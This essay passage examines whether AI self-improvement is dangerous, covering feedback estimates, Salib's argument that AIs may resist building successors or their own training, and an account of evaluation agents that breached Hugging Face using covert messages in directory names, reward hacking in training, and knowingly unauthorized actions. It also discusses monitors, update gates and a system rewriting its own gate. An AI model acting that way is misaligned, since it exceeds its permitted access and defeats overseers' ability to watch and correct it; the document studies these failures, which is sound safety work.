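METR has run a more direct test, on the task of training a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further one-percent gain took them about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models the optimised program and let each spend up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. The task is narrow, and a program that experts have polished for years may have few improvements left to find. Still, the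 result shows that a system can do a lot of routine research and add little where progress is hard.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to turn such evidence into a single test. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Historically, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency has gone with a rise of about 0.065 points. They also estimate that efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort, so in the long run 1% more effort yields about 1% more efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, a rise of 0.065 points must increase research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per point.

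They estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was still unclear. If AI has since made researchers four times as productive, as the staff survey suggests, each point raised productivity by about 9%, since 16 successive increases of 9% multiply it by about four. At 15% per point, the gain would have been about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the feedback was probably well below the threshold over the period as a whole.

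The effect per point may have risen recently, which an average would not show. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced all of the fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, the same assumption gives 9%. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect per point has probably been rising.

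The threshold is also uncertain. It is based on algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, although their review includes another estimate of a tenfold increase. Using that estimate and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the feedback would already be strong enough. But OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing faster than they assumed, the return on it is lower and the threshold is higher. The calculation is too uncertain to rely on much as a forecast. It is useful mainly because it identifies what companies would have to measure.

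The newest work is consistent with this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, from October, distinguishes AI's help with research from a reliable and sustained process of improvement, and considers the latter uncertain. This seems right, because Good's assumption about machines doing research is well supported, while there is much less evidence for his assumption about returns.

### Whether a system would decline to build its successor

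Good took it for granted that a machine able to build a better one would do so. Many writers on AI risk give a reason: greater ability helps with almost any goal. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, turns this reasoning around. People have cause to fear a more capable AI because they can't be sure that it will share their aims. An AI that could build a stronger successor would have the same cause for fear. (Salib uses words such as "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.)

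An AI that makes paper clips might consider building a better paper-clip maker. If it copies its own reward rule into the successor, and the rule gives each system credit only for the clips it makes itself, the two will compete for metal. Rewarding both for the same clips doesn't solve the problem, because training can teach a system to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need. Similarly, the paper-clip maker may have come to value bending metal, while its successor discovers casting and values that instead. The successor would then be a failure by the original AI's standards, however many clips it made.

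Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order AI acquires three abilities: recognising this danger, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its own aims. He expects recognition to come first, since most people can follow the argument but few can advance AI research, and alignment to come last, since nobody has managed it. An AI that developed in this order would refuse to improve itself until it had solved alignment. Salib predicts that progress would level off near human ability, "at least if AIs have their way", which would give people time to solve alignment themselves.

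The argument is weaker for a system that changes gradually. Suppose each change makes a system 2% more able and preserves 99% of its aims, and these effects compound. After a hundred changes, the system is about seven times as able and has kept 37% of its original aims. A system that looked a hundred steps ahead would have Salib's reason to refuse the first change, but one that compared each version only with the next might accept every change, and later versions would judge by the aims they had acquired. Small steps are also easier to test and undo, which reduces the danger that is supposed to deter the system.

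Salib allows that AI might improve by accident or while pursuing something else, but he expects it to stop once it recognises the risk. But if developers keep training a system, the system doesn't decide whether its weights change. It could stop the process only by resisting its training, which would worry its developers.

The argument still applies in part to an AI that is indifferent to its own survival. Salib acknowledges that an AI that wants as many paper clips as possible, whoever makes them, would not object to being replaced by a successor with the same aim. It would still object to a successor with a different aim. The argument fails only for a system that has no stake in what happens after its task is done. For example, an agent whose sole aim is to raise a model's test score by Friday has no reason to care what that model does on Saturday. Salib explicitly excludes AI tools that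 have no picture of their own goals and that people use to improve AI, though he calls them a serious danger.

The systems of 2026 seem closer to the agent with the Friday deadline. Salib reported that GPT-4 could already explain why one AI should fear a stronger one. Claude now leads a quarter of the research at a company that is building Claude's successors, and about 30,000 AI agents do research and engineering there at any one time. Being able to explain the danger has not made such systems refuse the work. Salib could reply that they don't pursue lasting goals of their own, but then his argument doesn't apply to the feedback now developing, in which people set the goal and AI does much of the work. It would apply only once systems had lasting goals, and Salib himself suggests that such systems might sabotage human research to keep rivals from appearing.

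## Whether learning itself is the source of the danger

In Salib's argument, whether an AI system builds its own successor depends on its goals. The other arguments also depend on something besides learning. Wiener's machine is dangerous only if it has the wrong purpose and can act on it before anyone can intervene. An out-of-date safety test matters only if the changed system can do harm, and an intelligence explosion is alarming because of what the resulting systems could do. A critic can therefore object that the dangers blamed on learning come from a system's goals, its competence or its access, meaning what it can reach and alter.

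### Drexler's distinction

The objection depends on separating what a system can learn from what it can do. Drexler, an engineer writing for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, observes that people use the word "intelligent" for both. They call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because of what he can already do. In people the two abilities usually go together, but one can exist without the other. If a drug stopped the expert from forming long-term memories, he could still solve hard problems, and people would still call him intelligent.

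Software developers routinely separate learning from use. A learning algorithm produces a system that need not contain the algorithm. Rewards shape the system's behaviour during training, but the finished system works without them. A developer can also pool the experience of many machines, whereas people learn mainly from their own experience, one event after another. For example, 10,000 self-driving cars might each record an hour of driving. The developer trains a new version on all 10,000 hours, tests it and sends the same fixed software to every car. The fleet improves with each version, although no car learns on the road.

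Drexler thinks it matters for control that a capable system need not keep learning. People can use a system that stays as they tested it, and decide separately when and where learning takes place. If competence always came with learning, every capable system could change and might therefore become unstable. He doesn't claim that a capable system is safe just because it stays the same, and he lists criminal use and adversarial manipulation among the remaining risks.

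The distinction is less clear for the language models of 2026. Drexler himself says that the ability to learn is a capability like any other, and freezing the weights doesn't remove it from a system that keeps notes.

### Changing one factor at a time

Learning could be necessary for a harm, could be sufficient to cause it, or could merely make it more likely or worse. Learning before release may also have different effects from learning during use.

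**A frozen model with dangerous knowledge.** Suppose a model explains how to make a nerve agent to anyone who asks, and its weights never change. Continued learning isn't necessary for the harm. Earlier learning contributed, since developers can only build such a model by training it. But machine learning isn't necessary to spread the instructions, because a chemist could put them in a text file. Nor is it sufficient for the harm, because somebody must still want to make the poison and have the materials.

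An unlimited learner can represent anything, learns forever and may rewrite all of its own code. If it could affect only a chessboard, it would become extremely good at chess and hurt nobody, so unlimited learning isn't sufficient for harm.

It is hard to make sure that the program can affect only the chessboard. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, Krakovna (2015) cites an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, had to design an oscillator on a configurable circuit board. It instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up an oscillating signal from nearby computers. Designers can close only the channels they know about, and a better learner is more likely to find the others. The chess program would also need a reason to use such a channel, but it might have one if a nearby computer stored good chess moves.

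A fixed controller can fail when conditions change. Suppose a controller opens a dam's gates when the reservoir is 90% full. The gates take six hours to open far enough, and in the worst storm on record the remaining space took ten hours to fill. Then a forest fire strips the hills, so rain runs off faster. In the next big storm the space fills in four hours, and water flows over the top of the dam before the gates have opened far enough.

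Learning played no part in this failure, so a machine can do serious harm without learning. The controller's inability to learn probably contributed to the failure. A controller that adjusted to how fast the water was rising might have opened the gates in time, although one that learned only from complete records of past storms would have failed in the first storm after the fire.

A machine with sound aims can cause harm even if it learns only facts. For example, a hospital assistant recommends doses with the sole aim of doing what is best for each patient, and it can learn new facts but cannot change in any other way. A clerk enters the strength of a painkiller as 1 milligram per millilitre, when it is really 10. A doctor orders 5 milligrams, and the assistant recommends 5 millilitres, which contain 50 milligrams.

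A copy frozen the day before would have given the right answer, so this accident depended on the assistant accepting new information. Accepting a false entry isn't strictly learning, but the assistant acquires true and false facts in the same way. The accident also required the clerk to make the mistake and a nurse to give the dose without noticing. Freezing the assistant would not reliably prevent such overdoses. If the hospital switched from the weaker solution to the stronger one, a frozen assistant would keep recommending 5 millilitres and cause the same overdose.

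True facts can also contribute to harm. If the assistant learns which patients live alone and keep strong painkillers at home, it can arrange deliveries better, but a thief who obtains its records can use them to choose whom to rob. In this case the learning works as intended, and the harm comes from the thief's aims and access.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Real incidents combine these factors. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the production machines that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. The test, ExploitGym, required each agent to attack a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

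The weights of these agents were very probably not changing during the attack. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the incident occurred during an internal evaluation. An evaluation ordinarily measures a model without adjusting it. In its technical report, OpenAI distinguishes the July evaluation runs from the May training runs, and says that the agents' training had overlapped with earlier misuse of the same infrastructure. The conclusion about the weights is an inference from how evaluations ordinarily work, and it applies only to the attacking agents, because OpenAI did not stop all training related to the research model until 25 July.

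The agents nevertheless learned as a group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They did this mainly by writing messages in the names of directories they created in Artifactory, the service from which they installed software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

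One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them on the board. The next day it found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose files, and hundreds of other agents then began working on the attack. An agent could also pass its research to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. These stored discoveries were lasting changes that came from experience and improved what the group could do. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

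The timeline also gives a rough test of how much the stored notes mattered. Agents had built a message board in May and June. OpenAI erased it when it rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July, then resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had regained internet access and started a new board. Deleting everything they had written therefore delayed them only briefly. The model's weights, the same kind of task and the remaining flaws in Artifactory were enough to start the behaviour again.

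Earlier training seems to have shaped those weights in a harmful way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was given a training task to recreate a software package. The agent exploited a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original package into its answer and received a high reward. Such attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI says this "may have contributed" to the model's conduct in July. This evidence comes from OpenAI itself, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

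Several causes had nothing to do with learning:

- **The tasks.** None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.
- **Access.** The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could use a shared service that did.
- **Supervision.** On 27 June an alert led staff to an improvised message board, and they advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.
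- **Instructions and surrounding software.** OpenAI later found that the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when a model ran with the instructions and software of its ChatGPT product. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, but they suggest that the same weights can be far more dangerous in one setting than in another.

The attack thus probably didn't require the agents' weights to keep learning. In practice it did require their earlier training, which gave them their hacking skill and probably also encouraged them to cheat. Learning through shared notes made the attack larger. None of this learning would have been enough without a route to the internet.

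### Learning as a safeguard

The dam controller example suggests a stronger objection to blaming learning, which is that a system that cannot learn will repeat its mistakes until somebody repairs or replaces it. OpenAI's response to the attack includes more training, with rewards that discourage unsafe behaviour and exercises in which agents must resist messages from unverified sources.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, goes further and makes learning the basis of safety. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues against giving machines fixed objectives because people cannot write down everything they care about. Krakovna summarises his concern that if an objective omits something important, a machine pursuing that objective is likely to push the omitted thing to an extreme. Her example is a self-driving car that must reach the airport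 as fast as possible and gives no value to speed limits or pedestrians.

Russell proposes a machine whose only aim is to satisfy people's preferences. It starts out uncertain about those preferences and learns about them from what people do. If somebody reaches for the off switch, that is evidence the machine is about to do something unwanted, so it has a reason to let them use it.

For example, suppose the machine is considering an action that has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30% chance of doing damage worth 15. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine asks first, and the owner always knows the right answer, the owner will permit the action only if it is good. Asking is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, so the machine does better by its own standard if it defers.

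This incentive depends on what the machine has learned. Once it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.75 and asking is worth 9.9. If delay reduces the value of asking by 0.2, the machine will act without asking. That is sensible if its confidence is justified, since people don't want an assistant that asks about everything. But if the machine has learned its owner's preferences incorrectly, the learning that was supposed to make it safe has removed its reason to accept correction.

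A machine also has less reason to defer to people if it learns, rightly or wrongly, that they often make mistakes. In the original example, suppose the machine estimates that the owner gives the wrong answer 40% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is then worth only 2.4, slightly less than acting at once.

Krakovna raises a different objection, that a system could understand human values perfectly without adopting them. Understanding evolution, for instance, hasn't led people to make reproduction their chief aim. The attack on Hugging Face fits this objection well. One agent called an action against the company "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, then returned to the goal of finding a solution. Wijk and colleagues found that agents generally recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway.

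The agents also worked hard to find out what would satisfy the automated scorer, but they got it wrong. Most of them already had the correct flag. They had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they attacked Hugging Face partly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. They were learning about an objective, as Russell's machine would, but their objective was a score, and they gave little weight to what people wanted.

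Russell can answer that his machine would adopt what it learned about people's preferences, because satisfying them would be its only aim. That holds for a machine with this aim, but developers in 2026 have no reliable way to train a system to have it or to confirm that they have succeeded. Learning about people is a safeguard only when the machine has the right aim and evidence that shows what people want. The coding assistant that gives way to anyone who pushes back also learned from people, but it learned what stops them complaining rather than what they want.

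### Experiments that could separate the two views

Those who blame learning can point out that training, rather than hand-written code, produces a modern system's habits and skills, and that the skills may let the system escape the limits on its access. On this view, goals and competence result from learning, so calling them the real causes of the danger doesn't rule out learning as a cause.

Defenders of learning can reply that similar training methods produce both harmless and dangerous systems, depending on the data and the rewards, so the remedy for a problem caused by a bad reward is a better reward. Machines that never learn also do harm, and banning learning would remove one of the main ways to correct a system.

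The two sides disagree partly because one asks where a dangerous ability came from and the other asks what would make the system safer now. Researchers could help answer the second question by comparing many frozen copies of a system with copies that keep learning. They would need to freeze the first group's stored notes too, and give both groups the same tasks and access.

Zhao and colleagues' tests of agents with stored notes come close to this design. On the web test, the notes made the agents more dangerous, but most of the problem existed without them. The proportions could differ for a system that learns for years or can change its weights.

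A further experiment could separate the effects of learning from those of the rewards that guide it. Researchers would train two models to the same level of competence, but remove from one model's training every reward they could find for breaking rules. If that model stayed within its limits when given impossible tasks, the defenders of learning would have good evidence that the rewards were at fault. If it exceeded its limits as often as the other model, the cause would more likely be competence itself, or something that training tends to produce regardless of the rewards.

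OpenAI has kept versions of its research model under restricted access and could try something similar on a sealed network. It could compare versions from before and after the cheating became common, with the message board blocked in half of the runs. The earlier versions would probably be less skilled, so researchers would have to choose tasks that the earlier and later versions did equally well. Otherwise a weaker model might look safer only because it couldn't find the way out.

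## Capping capacity and vetting a system's changes to itself

A developer who lets a system change itself needs a way to limit the changes, whether or not learning is the source of danger. Two such limits have a mathematical theory behind them. A capacity cap sets a maximum for the system's statistical capacity, and so limits how rich a set of rules it can choose from. An update gate is a test that each proposed change must pass before it takes effect. The system can keep learning under both limits, but only within a preset range.

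### A learner that keeps raising the degree

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, illustrate the problem with a learner that labels numbers between −1 and 1 as positive or negative. It computes a polynomial and uses the sign of the result as the label:

w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_d x^d

The degree, d, is the highest power. The label can switch at most d times as x goes from −1 to 1. The learner may raise the degree by one whenever this improves its score on the data it has.

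Suppose the numbers are outdoor temperatures, rescaled to fit the range, and the learner has to predict whether a household uses its heating. It has records of 20 days. The household heats the house below a certain temperature, but on three scattered days somebody forgot to turn the heating on or off. A polynomial of degree 1 switches once and gets 17 days right. Each of the odd days takes two more switches to fit, so a polynomial of degree 7 can get all 20 right. This raises the learner's score but makes its predictions worse, because in three narrow bands of temperature it now predicts the opposite of what the household normally does, and it will usually be wrong about new days in those bands. If the records keep growing and people keep forgetting, the learner will have to go on raising the degree forever to get every recorded day right.

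The VC dimension of these rules is d + 1, because d + 2 points with alternating labels would take d + 1 switches. A learner that can use any degree therefore has unlimited statistical capacity.

Changing how the learner trains, by contrast, leaves its capacity the same. If it adopts a faster method of adjusting the weights, it searches the same set of rules in another way. Wang and colleagues apply this distinction to coding agents. An agent that adds stored code templates, a planner or new tools can produce programs it couldn't produce before. If it keeps each addition because more of the visible tests pass, it may fit its whole series of decisions to those tests, much as the heating learner fits the forgetful days.

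### Everything the system could reach

The theorem concerns all the rules that a self-modifying system could ever use. Take every hypothesis class that the system could reach through changes it would accept, and combine all their rules into one large class, G. The system keeps the worst-case guarantee of PAC learning, under which a fixed number of examples is enough whatever source they come from, if and only if

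VC dimension of G ≤ K, for some finite number K

If G has a finite VC dimension, the standard PAC learning result applies to it. If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough. For any m, there are 2m points that G shatters. If these are all equally likely, a learner that has seen m examples has seen at most half of them. G contains a rule for every possible labelling of the rest, so the learner can only guess their labels, and for some labellings it will be wrong at least a quarter of the time on average.

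The mathematics is mostly standard, but Wang and colleagues add the choice of G. That choice matters because an inspector who checks only the system's current class can miss the problem. Suppose a system holds one polynomial at a time. A single polynomial can't shatter even one point, so the current class's VC dimension is always 0. But if the system can swap its polynomial for any other, G contains every polynomial and has infinite VC dimension.

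They also prove that self-improvement can take a system past this boundary. The proof assumes that the system can always find a change that adds capacity without worsening its fit to the data, and that it values capacity for its own sake. The second assumption is strong, since many learning methods penalise complexity. A system that doesn't value capacity may still cross the boundary if nobody stops it, but the proof no longer applies.

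A system can also lose its guarantee by cutting its memory down to a fixed number of states. It then can't learn a threshold that could lie anywhere among the whole numbers, because that requires being able to store a number of any size. This is true even though thresholds have a VC dimension of only 1.

### Two gates and what they cost

Wang and colleagues propose that every change should pass two gates:

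- **Capacity.** Before looking at any test results, the developer fixes a family of rules with a VC dimension of at most K. Every rule that the changed system could use must belong to this family.
- **Validation.** The developer measures the old and new versions on validation cases, which are examples kept out of training. The measured error must fall by at least 2ε + τ.

Here τ is the true improvement that the developer wants from each change, and ε is the error margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, no rule in the family has a measured error further than ε from its true error. For n validation cases, and leaving out a constant factor,

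ε ≈ √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Suppose the developer caps the heating learner at degree 9, which makes K equal to 10, and has 10,000 validation cases. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ε is √(13/10,000), or about 0.036. If the developer wants a true gain of at least 0.02, the measured error has to fall by 2ε + 0.02, or about 0.092. A version with a measured error of 0.300 can therefore be replaced only by one with a measured error of 0.208 or less. In the worst case, the old version's true error is 0.264 and the new one's is 0.244, which is still a gain of 0.02.

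The gates also limit how many changes the system can make. If its true error starts at 0.30 and no rule in the family has an error below 0.10, at most ten changes can each lower the error by 0.02. The limit is tighter if the developer uses the same validation cases throughout, as the theorem allows. The measured error can't start above 0.336 or end below 0.064, and each change must lower it by about 0.092, so the system can make at most two changes.

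The validation gate that provides this certainty also blocks many real improvements. A change that lowers the true error by 0.05 will usually fail, because the gate requires a measured gain of 0.092. Reducing that requirement to 0.03 takes about 520,000 validation cases. A richer family needs more cases. With a K of one million, it takes about 770 million to keep the error margin at 0.036. The formula gives no useful margin for today's language models, because their VC dimension is too high.

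The developer could avoid this by drawing fresh validation cases for every proposal. Neither version can then have adapted to the cases, and by a standard bound, the error margin for comparing two finished versions is about 0.015 with 10,000 cases, however rich the classes are. This uses up data quickly, but it lets the developer check whether a particular change is an improvement without capping capacity. The developer still needs the cap to reuse the same cases safely and to promise in advance that the system will be able to learn.

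### Capacity and danger

Every system confined to a fixed computer already has a capacity cap, which weakens the theorem as an argument for imposing one. One terabyte of storage is 8 trillion bits, which can specify at most 2^(8 trillion) different rules. Shattering d points takes at least 2^d rules, so the VC dimension can't exceed 8 trillion. A cap that high isn't useful, because the worst-case guarantee would require trillions of examples. The cap's size relative to the amount of data is what matters in practice, so Wang and colleagues let the cap rise as more data becomes available.

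A system without a useful cap may also learn well, as large networks do. Wang and colleagues accept this, but argue that a system that keeps enlarging its own class can't rely on continuing to learn well.

More importantly, losing the guarantee of reliable learning doesn't make a system powerful or hostile. The heating learner of degree 7 is just worse at predicting heating. A capacity cap would also allow a weapon that fires whenever a radar reading passes a learned threshold, because its VC dimension is only 1, even though it can kill people if the threshold is wrong or its owner intends harm.

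The validation gate has a similar gap, because it checks only the error that someone chose to measure. A gate that measures only coding scores can pass a change like the workflow AFlow selected, which refused far fewer harmful requests. Developers would have to measure harm separately and reject any change that increases it.

Like other PAC learning results, the theorem assumes independent data from one unchanging source. A system that acts on the world doesn't have such data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this case would require other mathematical tools, and they treat their guarantees as a baseline that doesn't carry over directly to systems in use.

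Nobody can directly measure the capacity of a complicated system, so in practice developers would also need a proxy, a quantity they can compute that never understates the capacity. Counting adjustable numbers would not work, because the sine-wave rule has only one and its VC dimension is infinite. The proxy must also cover combinations of changes. A new memory and a new planning tool might each preserve the guarantee alone but together make a much larger set of programs reachable. Wang and colleagues regard finding proxies that remain valid under such combinations as an open problem. Until somebody solves it, a regulator could not enforce a meaningful capacity cap on a commercial agent.

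### When corrections stop spreading

In a later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), the same researchers, Wang, Dorchen and Jin, make a more direct link to safety. They point out that safety training is itself a kind of learning, because people correct a system's answers and rely on it to generalise from the corrections. The researchers call a system "teachable" if it can still generalise from corrections after any series of changes it is permitted to make to itself.

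They worry that people can supply only a limited number of corrections while the system's capacity keeps growing. Suppose people correct 200 answers about dangerous chemicals. A system that can express any pattern of answers could store those corrections as 200 exceptions and answer the next such question as it did before. It would pass tests whose questions resembled those 200.

Corrections could lose their effect in other ways. A system might drop a concept such as consent from its internal representations because the concept didn't help its score, and later corrections about consent would then have no representation to change. Or it might give corrections less weight each time it changed how it learns. If each change cut the weight by 10%, about 12% would be left after 20 changes. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that a system which maximises reward has an incentive to do this whenever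 corrections lower its reward, but they don't claim to have seen it in any product.

The argument from capacity is the weaker part of the case. A large network can express 200 unrelated exceptions, but training tends to find simpler rules, and narrow training on bad behaviour has had broad effects beyond the cases trained on. We therefore can't tell from a system's capacity whether a correction in one case will carry over to others.

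Wang and colleagues trained the same small model on an artificial classification task in two ways, stopping one run at a set amount of training and letting the other continue for more than twice as long. Accuracy was almost identical, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The gap between test loss and training loss nearly doubled with longer training, from 0.030 to 0.058, but results varied so much between runs that the two ranges overlapped. The researchers then gave both models the same corrections, which improved performance on related cases by 0.0050 in the model that had stopped early and by 0.0044 in the other. That difference is much smaller than the spread within either group. Neither model changed its own code, and both had the same capacity throughout, so the experiment didn't test a cap on capacity or the vetting of self-changes. It shows at most that long training can make a model slightly harder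 to correct.

Wang and colleagues propose a test that is more useful than this evidence. Developers would give a system a fixed batch of corrections, measure how much its behaviour changes on related cases outside the batch, and reject any self-modification that reduces this change below a set minimum. They could run the test on a copy of the system without knowing its capacity. Wang and colleagues also suggest reserving some weights that only corrections can change, to guard against the system using up its ability to learn. They accept that this would reduce performance somewhat.

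A system that accepts corrections easily may also accept harmful ones. The hypothetical CodeBot stopped refusing requests because it responded to users who objected to its refusals. Requiring a minimum level of teachability would make a system safer only if the developers also controlled who could correct it.

### Programs that passed yesterday's tests

The most direct experiments on update gates are in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), in which language models repeatedly rewrote small programs that had to check permission before acting. The programs handled login sessions, file access, approval of tool use, and user consent. In each generation, the model proposed two new versions, usually to make the program more efficient without breaking any rule. A gate tested the proposals and the current version, and a selection rule decided which one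 would run next. The environment kept its own record of every action, so a program couldn't hide a forbidden action or succeed by refusing everything.

Each history began with a correct program that checked with the permission service before every action. In one set of tasks, a full permission check used 12 units, while checking whether a token's version number had changed used one. The models therefore learned to store the answer to a permission check and reuse it until the version number changed. Reusing the answer was safe under the original rules and passed all the tests.

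In one version of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues then changed the rules so that permission depended on a grant from another person further up a chain, who could withdraw it without changing the token's version number. A program that relied on the number kept acting after its permission was withdrawn. After the change, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had been editing were unsafe. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to fail by not completing permitted work, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. All of the original programs also stayed correct, because they had never used the version number as a shortcut.

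The unsafe programs were easy to repair, but some selection rules never chose the repaired versions. The researchers also built the tasks into two existing systems that keep an archive of programs and choose among them by score. Scores from before the change kept unsafe programs in use in 22 of 48 histories, all with GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor, although every one of those archives contained a correct program. In one case, a program from round 3 of editing stayed in use until round 100 because of its old score, even though it scored zero under the current rules and correct programs from rounds 9 and 13 were available.

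After the researchers updated all the scores and continued the search, none of the programs still in use were unsafe according to the original tests. On separately designed tests that combined events in new ways, the number of unsafe programs fell from 25 to 3, and the number of fully correct ones rose from 6 to 43. Current checks therefore removed most of the failures, but some programs still failed in situations that the original tests didn't include.

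A separate comparison of 72 histories shows which check matters most. The researchers could require current tests for the program the model was about to edit, the program about to run, or both.

| Tests for the program being edited | Tests for the program in use | Unsafe at the end, main tests | Unsafe at the end, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 22 | 23 |
| Current | Old | 22 | 23 |
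| Old | Current | 0 | 2 |
| Current | Current | 0 | 0 |

Checking only the starting point for the next edit did not change the final count. A developer with little time for testing should therefore first test whatever is about to run.

Even a current test helps only if the system acts on a failure. Many systems keep the present version whenever they reject all the proposed changes, so a program can keep running after it has failed. Zhang and colleagues took 42 failed programs and had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each propose repairs. In 14 cases, the failed program and both of its proposed replacements failed the tests. Returning to the original correct program restored safety in all 14 cases, while keeping the present version restored it in none. The two gates of Wang and colleagues have the same weakness. They only decide whether to accept a change, so they can't stop the present version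 if conditions shift and it becomes dangerous.

How soon a model finds a repair also depends on which version of the program it edits. Three weaker models left 14 of the 42 programs unsafe after six generations when they kept editing the current version, but only one when they went back to the original. The choice made hardly any difference for the two stronger models, because they repaired almost every program either way.

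Self-improvement still made the programs more efficient under these safeguards. Over 12 generations and 288 histories, the programs that had to pass the full set of tests from the start all ended up correct, and on average they took 43% less computing to run than the originals. The same was true when the system returned to an earlier program that passed the current tests. With weaker early testing and no return to earlier programs, the average saving was 61%, but only 193 of the 288 programs were correct. These savings exclude the computing used for testing. If each version did only one batch of routine work, testing used more computing than the new programs saved. At 100 batches per version, total computing, including tests, was about a third lower than with the original programs.

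The experiments favoured the safeguards in several ways. Each history began with a program known to be correct, so the system had something safe to return to. When the researchers introduced a rule that made every earlier program wrong, the only safe choice was to stop work until the model wrote a new program. That took one or two generations here, but a hospital or an electricity grid might not be able to wait. The researchers also announced each rule change and supplied new tests with it. Outside the laboratory, a system's operators may learn that a shortcut has become unsafe only when it causes harm.

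### Proof before any change

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on self-improving systems since the 1980s, set a much stricter condition than passing a test. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can make statements about itself.

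The machine starts with a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, whatever its makers know about the environment, and a utility function, which assigns a number to how well things go for the rest of the machine's life. One part of the program deals with the environment. Another part, the proof searcher, works through possible rewrites and possible proofs until it finds a rewrite for which it can prove

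utility of switching now > utility of continuing to search

Then the machine carries out the rewrite. Continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so proving this statement shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function. The proof doesn't have to calculate either utility. For example, the machine might prove that doubling the speed of a routine is worth the few moments the change takes, without working out the exact benefit.

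Schmidhuber's machine changes itself only when it can prove a gain over the whole of its remaining life. In the model that Wang and colleagues use, a system has to prove only an immediate gain in its own utility, so it can meet the condition at every step and still destroy its ability to learn. Schmidhuber's machine would take that later damage into account, provided that its axioms let it work out what the damage would be.

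Proof doesn't remove the need for correct assumptions. If the axioms included the false assumption that permission can change only when the token's version number changes, the machine could prove that storing permissions is safe, and it would fail just as the tested programs did when the rules changed. The utility function may also be wrong. In Schmidhuber's example, pressing a lever repeatedly earns the highest reward, and a short proof is enough to make the machine drop everything else and press it. The proof would be just as valid if the lever did harm that the utility function left out.

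The main drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Gödel's results imply that any consistent system of this kind has some true statements it cannot prove, and a real machine will also miss proofs that take too long to find. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, because he thinks people can't do much either without proof that a change is useful. But people often adopt useful changes based on trials. A machine could also reason from trials if its axioms covered probability and the source of the data, though somebody would have to get those axioms right. Nobody has axioms for proving that a change to a language model will make it more helpful to its users. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that rewrites coding agents, uses benchmark tests instead of proofs.

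Proof is more practical for narrow properties. A developer might require proof that a new routine always gives the same answers as the old one, or never writes outside a certain folder, and rely on tests for everything else. This would prevent some specific harms without a complete theory of what is useful.

### Protecting the gate

All of these gates fail if the system can change them. If the validation gate is a file the system can edit, the system can replace the required gain of 0.02 with −0.20, which lets through changes that make it much worse. Samuel dealt with a small version of this problem when he stopped his checkers program from changing the sign of the piece-advantage term.

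Wang and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the gate stays fixed or every change to it preserves the same cap. If a second gate checks changes to the first, something must protect the second gate too, and they don't claim to have solved this regress. In their 2026 paper, they list protections outside the system, such as monitors it cannot alter, limits built into hardware, and approval by an outside party, and note that each has limits.

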